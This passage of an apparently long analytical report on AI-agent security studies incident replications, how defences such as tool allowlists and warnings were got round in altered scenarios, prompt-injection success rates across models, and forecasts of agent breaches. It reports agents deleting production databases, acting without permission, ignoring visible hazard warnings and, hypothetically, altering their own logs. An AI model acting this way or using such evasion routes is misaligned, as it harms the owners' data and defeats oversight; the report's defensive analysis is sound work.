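About half of the replications also ran with defences from the original incident reports or the vendors' fixes. Where possible, Wang and colleagues then altered the scenario to get around the defence. Adding up the five models' sessions gives these totals:

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions in the altered scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model, or labels on untrusted text | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
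| Checks on tool use, such as allowlists and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Checks on tool use often failed because they matched the form of an action, which was all the altered scenario changed. One check scanned outgoing messages for account balances, so the altered request asked for the balances in an attached file, which the check didn't scan. A stricter check can avoid this. When approval of an MCP tool depended on its name, a tool that changed after approval caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions, compared with 0 of 16 when approval depended on a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the tool's description.

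The perfect score for confirmation is the least realistic result, because the simulated user approved only actions that the task required. A real employee may approve the fiftieth request of the day without reading it. The 27 confirmed sessions per model also covered only about nine scenarios. It is unclear whether confirmation leaves more tasks unfinished. One OpenAI model finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation and 94 of 234 without any defence, but the other four models finished a larger share with confirmation. The two groups had different tasks, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of confirmation.

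Wang and colleagues also tested warnings, using 7 to 11 replications per model in which that model usually caused harm. After each tool output, they added a note naming the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests delete the live database. Without the note, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. With it, harm fell to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% of sessions for the other models. A neutral note of the same length made little difference, and repeating the user's rule left harm at 67% to 80%. So the specific information mattered, although some models often ignored it. In 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, DeepSeek's model went ahead even though the hazard was visible.

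The experimenters could write such precise warnings because they already knew what would go wrong. A company can do the same for hazards it has found, but it could often remove the hazard instead, for instance by giving the tests their own database. The experiment also doesn't show how agents would respond to frequent false warnings.

### Could prompt-injection breaches be going unrecorded?

The catalogue contains only 2 real-world harms from prompt injection, but others may have gone undetected or been kept secret. People notice deleted data because they need it, but a Shadowleak-style theft may leave the victim no trace.

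Secrecy could hide more cases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases contain only published or volunteered information, while developers and the companies running the systems hold the detailed data. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of odd AI behaviour that users posted on X, adds that confidentiality may stop professional developers from sharing transcripts. These limits also affect records of failures that involve no attacker, but a hobbyist who has lost a folder of photos can post about it the same day, while a company that has lost customer data would probably consult lawyers first.

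*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to study how organisations should report security incidents involving agents. It describes further ways that attacks can be missed or go unreported. A compromised agent may alter its own logs. EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but an attacker who gradually plants instructions in an agent's memory may remain undetected for longer. Companies may also withhold reports for fear of exposing trade secrets. These are expert judgements about what could happen, not measurements of how many incidents go missing.

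There is some evidence of unrecorded attacks. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that attackers put malicious prompts into production AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. That is many more than 2, but an injected prompt isn't necessarily a successful theft, and CrowdStrike sells protection. A catalogue could also record a campaign against all of these organisations as one incident.

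Pustozerova and colleagues, however, say that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. They cite studies from 2023 and 2024, when companies ran far fewer agents. More recently, in the replications of twelve injection exploits on commercial products, the five models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. But the injected text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, and an attacker today would write new text instead of reusing a published exploit.

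Prompt injection could have caused as many real-world harms as no-attacker failures only if each injection harm were 31 times less likely to enter the catalogue than each no-attacker harm. A difference that large in recording seems unlikely if victims usually discover the theft, but it is possible if they almost never do. The records therefore justify spending now to prevent no-attacker failures, but they are not a reason to ignore prompt injection.

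### More incidents, or more agents?

A rising count has three possible sources:

recorded incidents = uses of AI systems × harms per use × share of harms recorded

At the pace of the year's first ten months, Wang and colleagues' catalogue would list about 92 incidents without an attacker for 2026, seven times the 2025 figure. To illustrate with invented numbers, if companies used agents five times as much and the share of harms made public rose by 40%, the count would rise sevenfold with no change in the risk per use. If use had grown tenfold and reporting had stayed the same, the risk per use would have fallen by about 30%.

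Most incidents involving an attacker are researchers' demonstrations, so their number depends on how many researchers are looking for flaws and depends little on how many companies use agents. The slower growth of these incidents therefore doesn't show that attacks are becoming relatively less dangerous.

Mengesha and colleagues show how misleading a raw count of incidents can be. AI Incident Database entries about chatbots that encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers estimate that US conversations of this kind rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which people sought support about self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. These estimates extend OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots, and the researchers' model gives only a 59% probability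 that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell. They couldn't classify the trend for cyberattacks, because attackers don't declare their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

Stanford HAI's survey with the consultancy McKinsey allows a rough estimate of the incident rate, because the number of organisations asked is known. The share reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 55%. The 8% is lower than the figure in any of the security surveys, probably because the question used the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm. Incidents may still have become more frequent, since the proportion of affected organisations that had three to five of them rose from 30% to 50%.

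A better denominator would match the kind of failure. For accidental deletions, it would be the number of tasks agents carried out with permission to change live data. For theft by prompt injection, it would be the number of tasks in which an agent that met the three conditions read outside content. The number of attempted attacks would be even more useful, because it would distinguish weaker defences from more frequent attacks, but nobody can count attempts that go unnoticed.

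Dividing incident counts by a measure of deployment would separate changes in risk from changes in deployment, but changes in reporting would still distort the trend. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes correcting for delays between an event and its report, and using Google search trends to adjust for public attention. The bias could run in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that growing interest in AI produces more reports, while individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It says under-reporting is probably the larger effect. Following the same companies every year, with the same logging and the same reporting rules, would be more reliable.

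Pustozerova and colleagues list what those logs should contain, including the agent's messages, what it read from and wrote to memory, the tools it used, and whose permissions it was using. New laws are unlikely to make such data public soon. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that this duty applies only when an incident causes harm, not whenever a system is compromised. It wouldn't cover a flaw like EchoLeak unless the flaw led to such harm. Mengesha and colleagues add that the Act doesn't require authorities to combine the reports or publish them. EU aviation rules offer a precedent for fuller reporting. They combine mandatory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details, and protect the people who report from punishment.

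## What has been forecast, and how far can the forecasts be trusted?

Few published forecasts put a number on how often companies' AI systems will be breached. Gartner published one in April 2026, but its announcement doesn't define the incidents it counts or explain where the figures came from. Several other forecasts are worded so loosely that almost any outcome would fit, and some concern attackers' use of AI or cybercrime in general. Forrester's forecast for 2026 is specific enough to score, and only half of it has clearly come true. A security team can still use such figures as a rough starting point and correct them with its own incident record.

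### Gartner's forecast for AI applications

Gartner predicts that by 2028, 25% of enterprise generative AI applications will have at least five minor security incidents a year, up from 9% in 2025. It expects the share with at least one major incident a year to reach 15% by 2029, up from 3% in 2025. It attributes the increases to immature security practices and the new attack routes created by agents and the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

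The announcement doesn't say what separates a minor incident from a major one. If a company's support agent emails one customer's order history to another, the incident could be minor because it affected one person, or major because the company may have to report it to a regulator. It is also unclear whether a prompt injection that a filter stopped counts as an incident. If it does, an agent that reads public email could have five in a week. "Application" could also mean either a product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or each company's installation of it.

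Gartner doesn't say whether its 2025 figures of 9% and 3% came from a survey, incident reports or its analysts' judgement, and it gives no sample size or margin of error. It also doesn't explain how it got from those figures to the ones for 2028 and 2029. Subscribers to its research may get more detail than the public does. But without the definitions, nobody outside the firm will be able to tell in 2028 whether the forecast was right.

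### What the percentages imply

The share of applications with five or more minor incidents nearly triples, which sounds as if the risk nearly triples. It may rise much less than that. Suppose every application averages λ minor incidents a year, and the incidents are independent of one another. The number of incidents then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly n incidents is e^−λ λⁿ/n!. The probability of at least five is one minus the probabilities of zero to four:

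P(five or more) = 1 − e^−λ (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24)

The share of applications with at least five minor incidents is 9% when the average number of incidents, λ, is about 2.4, and 25% when λ is about 3.4. The average therefore rises by only about 40%. The share rises faster because five is well above the 2025 average, so a modest increase in the average pushes many more applications past that threshold. If the threshold were one incident instead of five, the share would rise from 90% to 97% on the same assumptions.

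Real applications don't all face the same risk. An agent that reads email from the public and can query customer records is more exposed than one that summarises meeting notes. The table below compares equal risk with two unequal distributions, both invented for illustration. In the second row, incident rates follow an exponential distribution, so most applications have low rates and a few have high ones. The probability of five or more incidents is (m/(1 + m))⁵, where m is the mean rate. In the third row, quiet applications average 0.5 incidents a year and busy ones average 8, and the forecast comes true because the busy share grows from 10% to 28%.

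| Risk across applications | Mean incidents, 2025 | Mean incidents, 2028 | Increase | Share with at least one, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere | 2.35 | 3.37 | 43% | 90% |
| Exponential spread | 1.62 | 3.13 | 94% | 62% |
| Quiet and busy groups | 1.25 | 2.58 | 107% | 45% |

So Gartner's forecast could mean 40% more minor incidents or twice as many. The last column is some evidence that some applications are at more risk than others. Only about half of the respondents in Salt Labs' survey and Gravitee's November survey reported an agent-related incident, and many of their companies presumably run several applications. If every application averaged 2.4 incidents a year, nearly every company should have had at least one. But companies may miss minor incidents or not think them worth reporting.

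The major-incident forecast depends less on these assumptions. If all applications have the same rate, the formula used earlier for the surveys, λ = −ln(1 − p), gives 0.030 major incidents per application in 2025 and 0.163 in 2029, a 5.3-fold rise. If the rates instead follow an exponential distribution across applications, the rise is 5.7-fold. The two results are close because few applications would have more than one major incident in a year.

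A 5.3-fold rise in major incidents over four years is about 52% a year, compared with 13% a year for minor incidents if all applications are equally at risk. Gartner may expect incidents to become more serious, although it doesn't say so, or the risk may be concentrated in some applications. If the other applications had no minor incidents, minor incidents would grow by about 41% a year, much closer to the growth rate for major ones.

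If a company has 20 independent applications, each with a 3% chance of a major incident in a year, it has a 46% chance of at least one. If the chance for each is 15%, the company's chance is 96%. If all 20 instead always fail together, the company's chances stay at 3% and 15%.

Gartner's figure of 3% per application looks high in a rough comparison with Stanford HAI's survey, in which 8% of organisations reported a harmful AI incident in 2025. At 3%, a company with three independent applications would have a 9% chance of a major incident, and many companies run more than three. Gartner's figure could still be right if incidents cluster in a few companies, if "major" includes incidents without harm, or if organisations miss many of their incidents.

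### Gartner's other forecasts

In 2024 Gartner predicted that by 2028, 25% of enterprise breaches would be traced to abuse of AI agents by outsiders and malicious insiders, according to Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI*. In June 2026 it again predicted 25% by 2028, this time for breaches that "vector through agent-based attack surfaces" (Gartner, 2026). It blamed weak machine identities (the accounts and keys that software uses to log in) and a lack of controls that take context into account.

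The forecast's wording changed between 2024 and 2026, but the 25% figure and the forecast year stayed the same. The 2024 version could cover a criminal using an AI agent to break into an ordinary payroll server. The 2026 version appears to cover only attacks that pass through an agent, presumably the victim's own. It would be a coincidence if careful estimates of these two different events both came to 25%. Neither version seems to cover failures with no attacker, such as the Replit deletion.

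A forecast of the share of breaches also doesn't predict how many breaches there will be. The share involving agents could reach 25% because attacks on them rose sharply, or because companies got better at stopping phishing. In IBM's latest study, more than 20% of breached organisations reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. That figure isn't directly comparable with Gartner's, because IBM counted organisations instead of breaches and included AI that isn't an agent. Whether Gartner's forecast is judged correct in 2028 may therefore depend mostly on whose data people use.

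In March 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of all enterprise incident response effort would focus on custom-built AI applications by 2028. Effort is different from the number of incidents. Christopher Mixter, a Gartner analyst, says that AI incidents can take longer to resolve because most security teams lack clear processes for them. If AI applications cause a share f of incidents and each takes k times as long as an ordinary one, then

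share of effort = kf / (kf + 1 − f)

If each incident involving an AI application took three times as much effort as any other incident, AI applications would take up half the effort while causing only a quarter of the incidents. The forecast also leaves out AI products that a company buys, such as Copilot.

In the same release, Gartner forecasts that through 2027, manual compliance processes will "expose" 75% of regulated organisations to fines above 5% of global revenue. This would be very hard to refute, because an organisation can be exposed to a fine without ever paying one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester: Agentic AI-Powered Breach Will Happen in 2026* mentions an older Gartner forecast that AI agents will halve the time criminals need to hijack exposed accounts. That forecast can be checked in 2027, but it concerns attackers' tools, so it wouldn't show how often companies' own agents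 are at fault.

### Forrester's breach with dismissals

The analyst firm Forrester made a forecast with an earlier deadline in *Predictions 2026*, which says that an agentic AI deployment will cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals. Forrester made the prediction before 2026 began, since SecurityBrief New Zealand covered it on 2 October 2025 in *Forrester forecasts agentic AI breaches & quantum spending surge by 2026*.

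The breach has happened. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, says that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its production database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that PocketOS's customers lost reservations. If Crane's account is right, this was a breach without an attacker, like the Replit deletion.

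An incident at Meta also comes close. An AI agent posted flawed advice on an internal forum without permission, and an employee followed it. For more than two hours, engineers could then see large amounts of company data that they weren't authorised to see, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent, ended up exposing user data*. Meta said that "no user data was mishandled".

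The dismissals are harder to confirm, and neither report mentions any. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026, a few months after its agents breached Hugging Face, but Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling* gives the reason as the researchers' own handling of sensitive information, not anything the agents did. Companies don't always announce dismissals or the reasons for them, so dismissals that match the forecast may have happened without becoming public. For now, the forecast is half right, with the dismissals unconfirmed.

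The half that came true was also easy to predict. Replit's agent had already deleted SaaStr's live database in July 2025, and Forrester itself said that generative AI had caused several data breaches since 2022. A forecast that something will happen to at least one company can be nearly certain to come true even when the risk to each company is tiny. If 100,000 companies each had a one-in-10,000 chance of a public breach, the chance of at least one would be 99.995%.

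Forrester has reviewed its own record, but only in a webinar that non-clients had to pay $300 to watch. Forrester said the mid-year *Predictions 2026* (2026) webinar, on 17 July, would show which predictions had come true or were on track.

### Experian's claim about human error

Experian, a credit-reporting company that also sells breach response services, predicted that AI agents "may overtake human error as the leading cause of data breaches". Because of the word "may", no outcome can prove this wrong. The two causes also overlap. Experian's *2026 Data Breach Industry Forecast* attributes 68% to 95% of breaches to human error, including phishing and other scams. If a criminal's AI agent writes a phishing email and an employee falls for it, the breach belongs in both categories.

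As a firm forecast, the 68% figure looks wrong so far. In IBM's 2025 study, attackers used AI in 16% of breaches. In its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*, they used it in one in four malicious breaches, which is still far below 68%. The 2026 report also gives a 56% increase in AI-driven attacks, but this may be the same finding, since 25% is 56% more than 16%. However, IBM's data end in February 2026, so they cover only the first two months of the year.

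Experian's use of evidence is another reason for caution. It supports its earlier prediction that internal fraud would rise by noting that 61% of US companies had suffered insider breaches in the previous two years, but a single percentage can't show a rise. For another earlier prediction, that more young people would take up hacking, part of its evidence is the share of American teenagers who had experienced cyberbullying, which doesn't measure hacking. Experian also says that 97% of participants in IBM's 2025 study reported an AI-related security incident. According to IBM's *Cybersecurity trends*, only 13% did, and 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls.

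### Predictions for 2027

Forrester's *Cybersecurity Trends* blog announced the firm's next predictions on 30 September 2026. According to Professional Security's *AI, cyber predictions*, one is that a company will cause a data breach by switching AI models to control its costs. This is plausible because models can respond very differently to the same hazard, as they did when Wang and colleagues tested warnings. But this is another forecast of a single event anywhere in the world, and outsiders could score it only if the company admitted why the breach happened.

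The security vendor TrendAI expects that by the end of 2027 criminal markets will price compromised systems by their AI access, according to IT-Online's *Security threats to look out for in 2027* (2026). TrendAI's researchers found more than 23,000 internet-exposed installations of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different AI models. Over 3,000 had MCP enabled. Attackers could exploit these installations, but the count doesn't show how many they have exploited.

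In *AI, trusted access, criminal services are changing the outlook for defenders* (2026), Derek Manky of the security company Fortinet warns about attackers who hijack agents and use the agents' legitimate permissions to steal data. Manky also says that events in 2026 supported the company's previous forecast that automation and specialisation would help criminals expand and work more efficiently, but that forecast would be hard to get wrong. Manky gives no probability or rate for agent hijacking, so a security team can't use the warning to estimate how often it will happen.

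### An expert panel on cybercrime and AI harm

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel on AI, asks much more precise questions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their median answers.

The experts forecast financial losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If AI progresses slowly through 2030, the median expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. With rapid progress, the figures are $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion, and the experts give a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion by 2031.

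The panel's median forecast implies that rapid AI progress would add a lot to losses, but that losses would still grow more slowly than in the recent past. Reported losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing about 27% a year. Reaching $70 billion in 2031 would take growth of about 22% a year, and reaching $46 billion about 14%.

These figures cover online crime of every kind, so a company can't turn them into a breach rate for its AI systems. They include voice-cloning fraud that doesn't involve any company's AI agent, and they leave out incidents that aren't crimes, such as an agent deleting its owner's database.

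The panel also estimated the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters see a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives a rough estimate of about 16% by 2031. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. These forecasts are for a single event anywhere in the world, far larger than the breaches most companies need to plan for.

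The panel's main advantage is that its questions specify which events count. One question was when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute didn't count the suspension, because Anthropic had already released the models. Gartner's announcement has no comparable rule for deciding whether an incident is major.

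It is too early to score most of these forecasts:

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner: applications with minor or major incidents | 2028 and 2029 | Not due, and no public definition to score it by |
| Gartner: 25% of breaches through agents | 2028 | Not due, and sensitive to the choice of breach data |
| Gartner: half of incident response effort | 2028 | Not due, and would need records of hours spent |
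| Forrester: public breach with dismissals | 2026 | Breach happened, dismissals unconfirmed |
| Experian: AI agents may overtake human error | 2026 | Impossible to refute as worded, but unlikely as a firm claim |
| Forecasting Research Institute: cybercrime losses | 2026, 2028 and 2031 | Awaiting the FBI's total for 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: major AI harm event | 2050 | Not due |

### Updating a forecast with a company's own record

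A company's own incident record covers the right systems, and its security team can apply the same definitions every year, but the record is usually short. One incident in three years and three incidents in nine years both suggest a rate of 0.33 a year, but the longer record is much stronger evidence for it. Bayesian updating combines a short record with an outside estimate and gives each a weight.

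The team first describes its outside estimate as a spread of possible rates, called a prior. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, which gives each rate λ a density proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ)

The distribution has shape a, rate b and mean a/b. With a = 2 and b = 4, the mean is 0.5 incidents a year, and the prior has about as much weight as a four-year record with two incidents. For comparison, Gartner's 3% for 2025 implies about 0.5 major incidents a year for a company with 16 applications.

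Suppose the company then has k incidents in t years. If the incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the probability of that record is proportional to λ^k e^(−λt). Multiplying this by the prior adds the exponents, so the result is another gamma distribution, with shape a + k and rate parameter b + t. After one incident in three years, the shape is 2 + 1 = 3 and the rate parameter is 4 + 3 = 7. The new mean is 3/7, or 0.43 incidents a year, which lies between the prior mean of 0.5 and the observed rate of 0.33.

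The chance of at least one incident next year is an average over all the rates that are still possible:

P(at least one) = 1 − ((b + t)/(b + t + 1))^(a+k) = 1 − (7/8)³ ≈ 33%

Before the team looked at its record, the same formula gave 36%, so three years of data have changed the forecast very little. The rate itself remains uncertain, and the middle 90% of the new distribution runs from 0.12 to 0.90 incidents a year. Other records and priors give these results:

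| Prior | Three-year record | New mean per year | Chance of at least one next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 4 | No incidents | 0.29 | 23% |
| a = 2, b = 4 | One incident | 0.43 | 33% |
| a = 2, b = 4 | Three incidents | 0.71 | 49% |
| Weaker: a = 0.5, b = 1 | One incident | 0.38 | 28% |
| Stronger: a = 20, b = 40 | One incident | 0.49 | 38% |

All three priors have a mean of 0.5, but with the strong one, the company's experience barely changes the estimate. Little is known about how analysts produced the published figures, so a team that bases its prior on them has good reason to keep it weak.

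The estimate needs a correction for incidents the team missed. If the team detects only half of its incidents, three years of records count as only a year and a half of complete records. The new mean is then 3/5.5, or 0.55 a year, and the chance of at least one incident next year rises to 39%. The team has to guess its detection rate, but leaving out the correction means assuming that it detects every incident.

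The calculation also assumes constant risk, which is doubtful while companies are adding agents and connecting them to more data. One simple remedy is to give older years less weight. If the latest year counts fully, the one before it half and the oldest a quarter, the record counts as 1.75 years. The mean is then 0.52 for an incident in the latest year and 0.39 for one in the oldest.

A company can also use its own record to test Gartner's forecast. If 15% of applications have at least one major incident in 2029, and the risks are equal and independent, a company with 16 applications should expect about 2.6 incidents that year and would have only a 7% chance of having none. A company that had none would have reason to suspect that its applications are safer than average, that it is missing incidents, or that the forecast was too high.

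## How do wider data access and communication between agents change the risk?

Wider data access lets thieves make use of more agents and gives attackers more places to leave instructions. How often those instructions work depends heavily on the model. In tests from 2026, attackers succeeded about 2% of the time against the best models and more than 90% of the time against the worst. When agents communicate, one compromised agent could also compromise others. Experiments show this can happen, but nobody has published a rate of spread for production systems, and few recorded incidents involve several agents.

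### What one more connection adds

A new connection can give an agent more data to lose, more untrusted text to read or another way to send data out. How much this adds to the risk depends on what the agent already has. Suppose a support agent reads and answers customers' emails but can't look anything up. A hostile email might make it write something foolish, but the agent has little data to steal. Once the company connects the order database, the agent has private data as well as untrusted text and a way to send data out, so the same email could make it reveal another customer's address. A second database would expose more data to theft but wouldn't add a new way to steal it.

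If each condition becomes modestly more common, the combination of all three becomes much more common. If each condition held in 50% of applications, independently of the other two, 12.5% of applications (0.5³) would meet all three. At 80% each, 51% (0.8³) would. Making each condition 1.6 times as common would therefore make the dangerous combination about four times as common.

The conditions are rarely independent, because one connection often meets several of them. A mailbox, for example, holds private messages, receives text from strangers and sends replies. If each condition held in 50% of a company's applications, the share meeting all three could be anywhere from zero to 50%, depending on how much the conditions overlap. If each held in 80%, the share would be between 40% and 80%, even if the company kept the conditions apart as far as possible.

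### How much access agents already have

Nearly three-quarters of respondents to a survey for Aembit, which sells access management for software, said that agents often receive more access than necessary, ITPro reports. Just over half said that agents at least occasionally inherit access meant for people or other systems. An agent that uses a finance manager's account can open everything the manager can, even if its only task is to file receipts.

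Some agents use their excess access. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, about a quarter of whom had seen an agent get into data it should not have seen. In Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), about 16% of all respondents reported that an agent had reached such data, or 32.5% of those who reported an unauthorised action. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and Salt's includes suspected cases, but their results are reasonably close.

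Agents also tend to keep access they don't need. An executive at Illumio, which sells tools that limit access, told Zorz that companies plan to tighten an agent's permissions once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio benefits if customers believe this, but the claim is plausible because an agent with too much access works well until something goes wrong.

Agents usually log in through machine accounts. Recorded Future's *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI* (2026) warns of "thousands of non-human entities" with elevated permissions, but this is not a measured count. In the Aembit survey, 68% of organisations could not accurately tell agents' activity from people's, so they would struggle to work out which permissions an agent uses.

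MCP is spreading, although the figures for its use differ widely. Salt found MCP-related infrastructure in 16.7% of its customers' environments in January 2026 and in 21.6% in August. In Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026), 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Snyk's figure is probably higher because it counts individual developers, who tend to adopt such tools early. Both companies sell security products and measured only environments they could see.

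One in seven of the developers with MCP servers had at least one security finding, meaning a flaw that Snyk's software detected, not a breach. Snyk also confirmed 392 prompt injections in tool descriptions, the text that explains to a model what a tool does. Connecting to a tool can therefore expose an agent to hostile text before it opens any email or document. Nightfall AI's *Nightfall Report* (2026) counted 608 different MCP-related packages in use, nearly 200 of them at one organisation, which has to trust the maintainers of all of those packages.

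### Why a hundred attempts are not a hundred chances

More connections also mean more attempts, because an agent that reads email, web pages and shared documents will come across more hostile text than one that reads only email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 1%, ten attempts give a 10% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give 63%.

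Some published tests include results for both one attempt and many, so they can be used to check the assumption of independence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* has figures for an older Claude model. Anthropic published newer ones in July 2026 in its system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the tests it ran before release. The table compares the formula's predictions with the measured results.

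| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 9 of 14 scenarios | 1 of 14 scenarios |

The formula predicts too many successes in every row, most of all in the last. Anthropic's attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the attacker had found a weakness that it could exploit about 7.5% of the time.

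Suppose 5% of a company's agents have a weakness that an attack exploits 20% of the time, and the rest are immune. The average success rate is 1%, but if an attacker makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, it would be about 63%.

Attackers also repeat themselves. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model. Researchers then trained the model on each tool's successful attacks. One tool produced 7,132 and the other 4,282, but training on the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four set-ups. The researchers attribute this at least partly to many of the attacks being rewordings of a few tricks. If so, a thousand such emails amount to something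 closer to one independent attempt than to a thousand.

Attackers who learn from their failures increase the risk. Ready-made attacks got past a stronger defence from the same researchers in less than half a percent of attempts, but attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen for their known weaknesses. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

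Dependence between injection attempts changes the chance that at least one succeeds but not the expected number of successes, as with incidents that hit several applications at once. A company can therefore still estimate its frequency of successful injections by multiplying attempts by the average success rate, as long as that average reflects the attacks it faces and the agents it runs.

### How often prompt injection succeeds against current models

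The tests below all measure indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text arrives in something the agent reads. *FrontierBreach* comes from PromptArmor, an AI security vendor. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched its public tracker in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the tracker's results.

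| Test | Conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, run by Anthropic | 28 scenarios, success within 15 attempts, no added safeguards on Claude | Claude Opus 5: 2.0%. Muse Spark: 16.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0%. GPT-5.6 Luna: 43.9% |
| Anthropic, coding | 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios | Claude Opus 5: 13 scenarios, or 4 with added safeguards |
| Anthropic, web browsing | 10 attempts on each of 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5: 11 scenarios, or none with added safeguards |
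| FrontierBreach | Long office tasks, medium effort, k = 5 (probably five runs per task) | Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.4%. GPT-6 Astra: 7.6%. Claude Opus 5: 10.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3%. Grok 4.5: 91.4% |
| Gray Swan tracker | Success within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon: 2.3%. Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64.7%. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: 94.3% |

The same model can score very differently in different tests. Claude Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark and 10.0% on FrontierBreach. GPT-5.6 Sol looked ten times as vulnerable as Opus 5 on one benchmark and about three times on the other. A security team can use such tests to avoid the weakest models, but a difference of a few points between two strong ones means little. In PromptArmor's results, for example, the margins of error for Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra overlap.

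The testers chose attacks that were likely to work. For the Gray Swan benchmark, they kept 1,130 attacks that had succeeded against several models, and PromptArmor advertises its attacks' high success rates against leading models as a strength of its test. An ordinary criminal's emails would probably succeed less often. But the attacks were fixed, and someone determined to break a particular model could tailor new ones to it.

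Each tester also has an interest in the results. Anthropic's comparison favours its own product, although the test conditions don't obviously favour Claude, which ran without added safeguards while rival models may have had theirs. PromptArmor gains if models look vulnerable. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, but it developed its benchmark with model developers and other partners.

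OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Cross took the indirect figure from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card, so it is third-hand. It is comparable with the results in the table only if the attacks were similar. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared what developers had published about prompt injection. Anthropic had tested four kinds of use and OpenAI one, against known attacks, while Google had published no such test.

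Models have become better at resisting prompt injection. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. In July, attacks on Opus 5 in a similar test succeeded on 0.54% of attempts and broke 1 scenario in 14 (7%). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) treats such results as progress on specific cases but maintains that general prevention is impossible.

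Some older tests have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score near the maximum on the commonly used ones. Anthropic dropped one benchmark for the same reason. A vendor that quotes a near-perfect score may therefore be using an outdated test.

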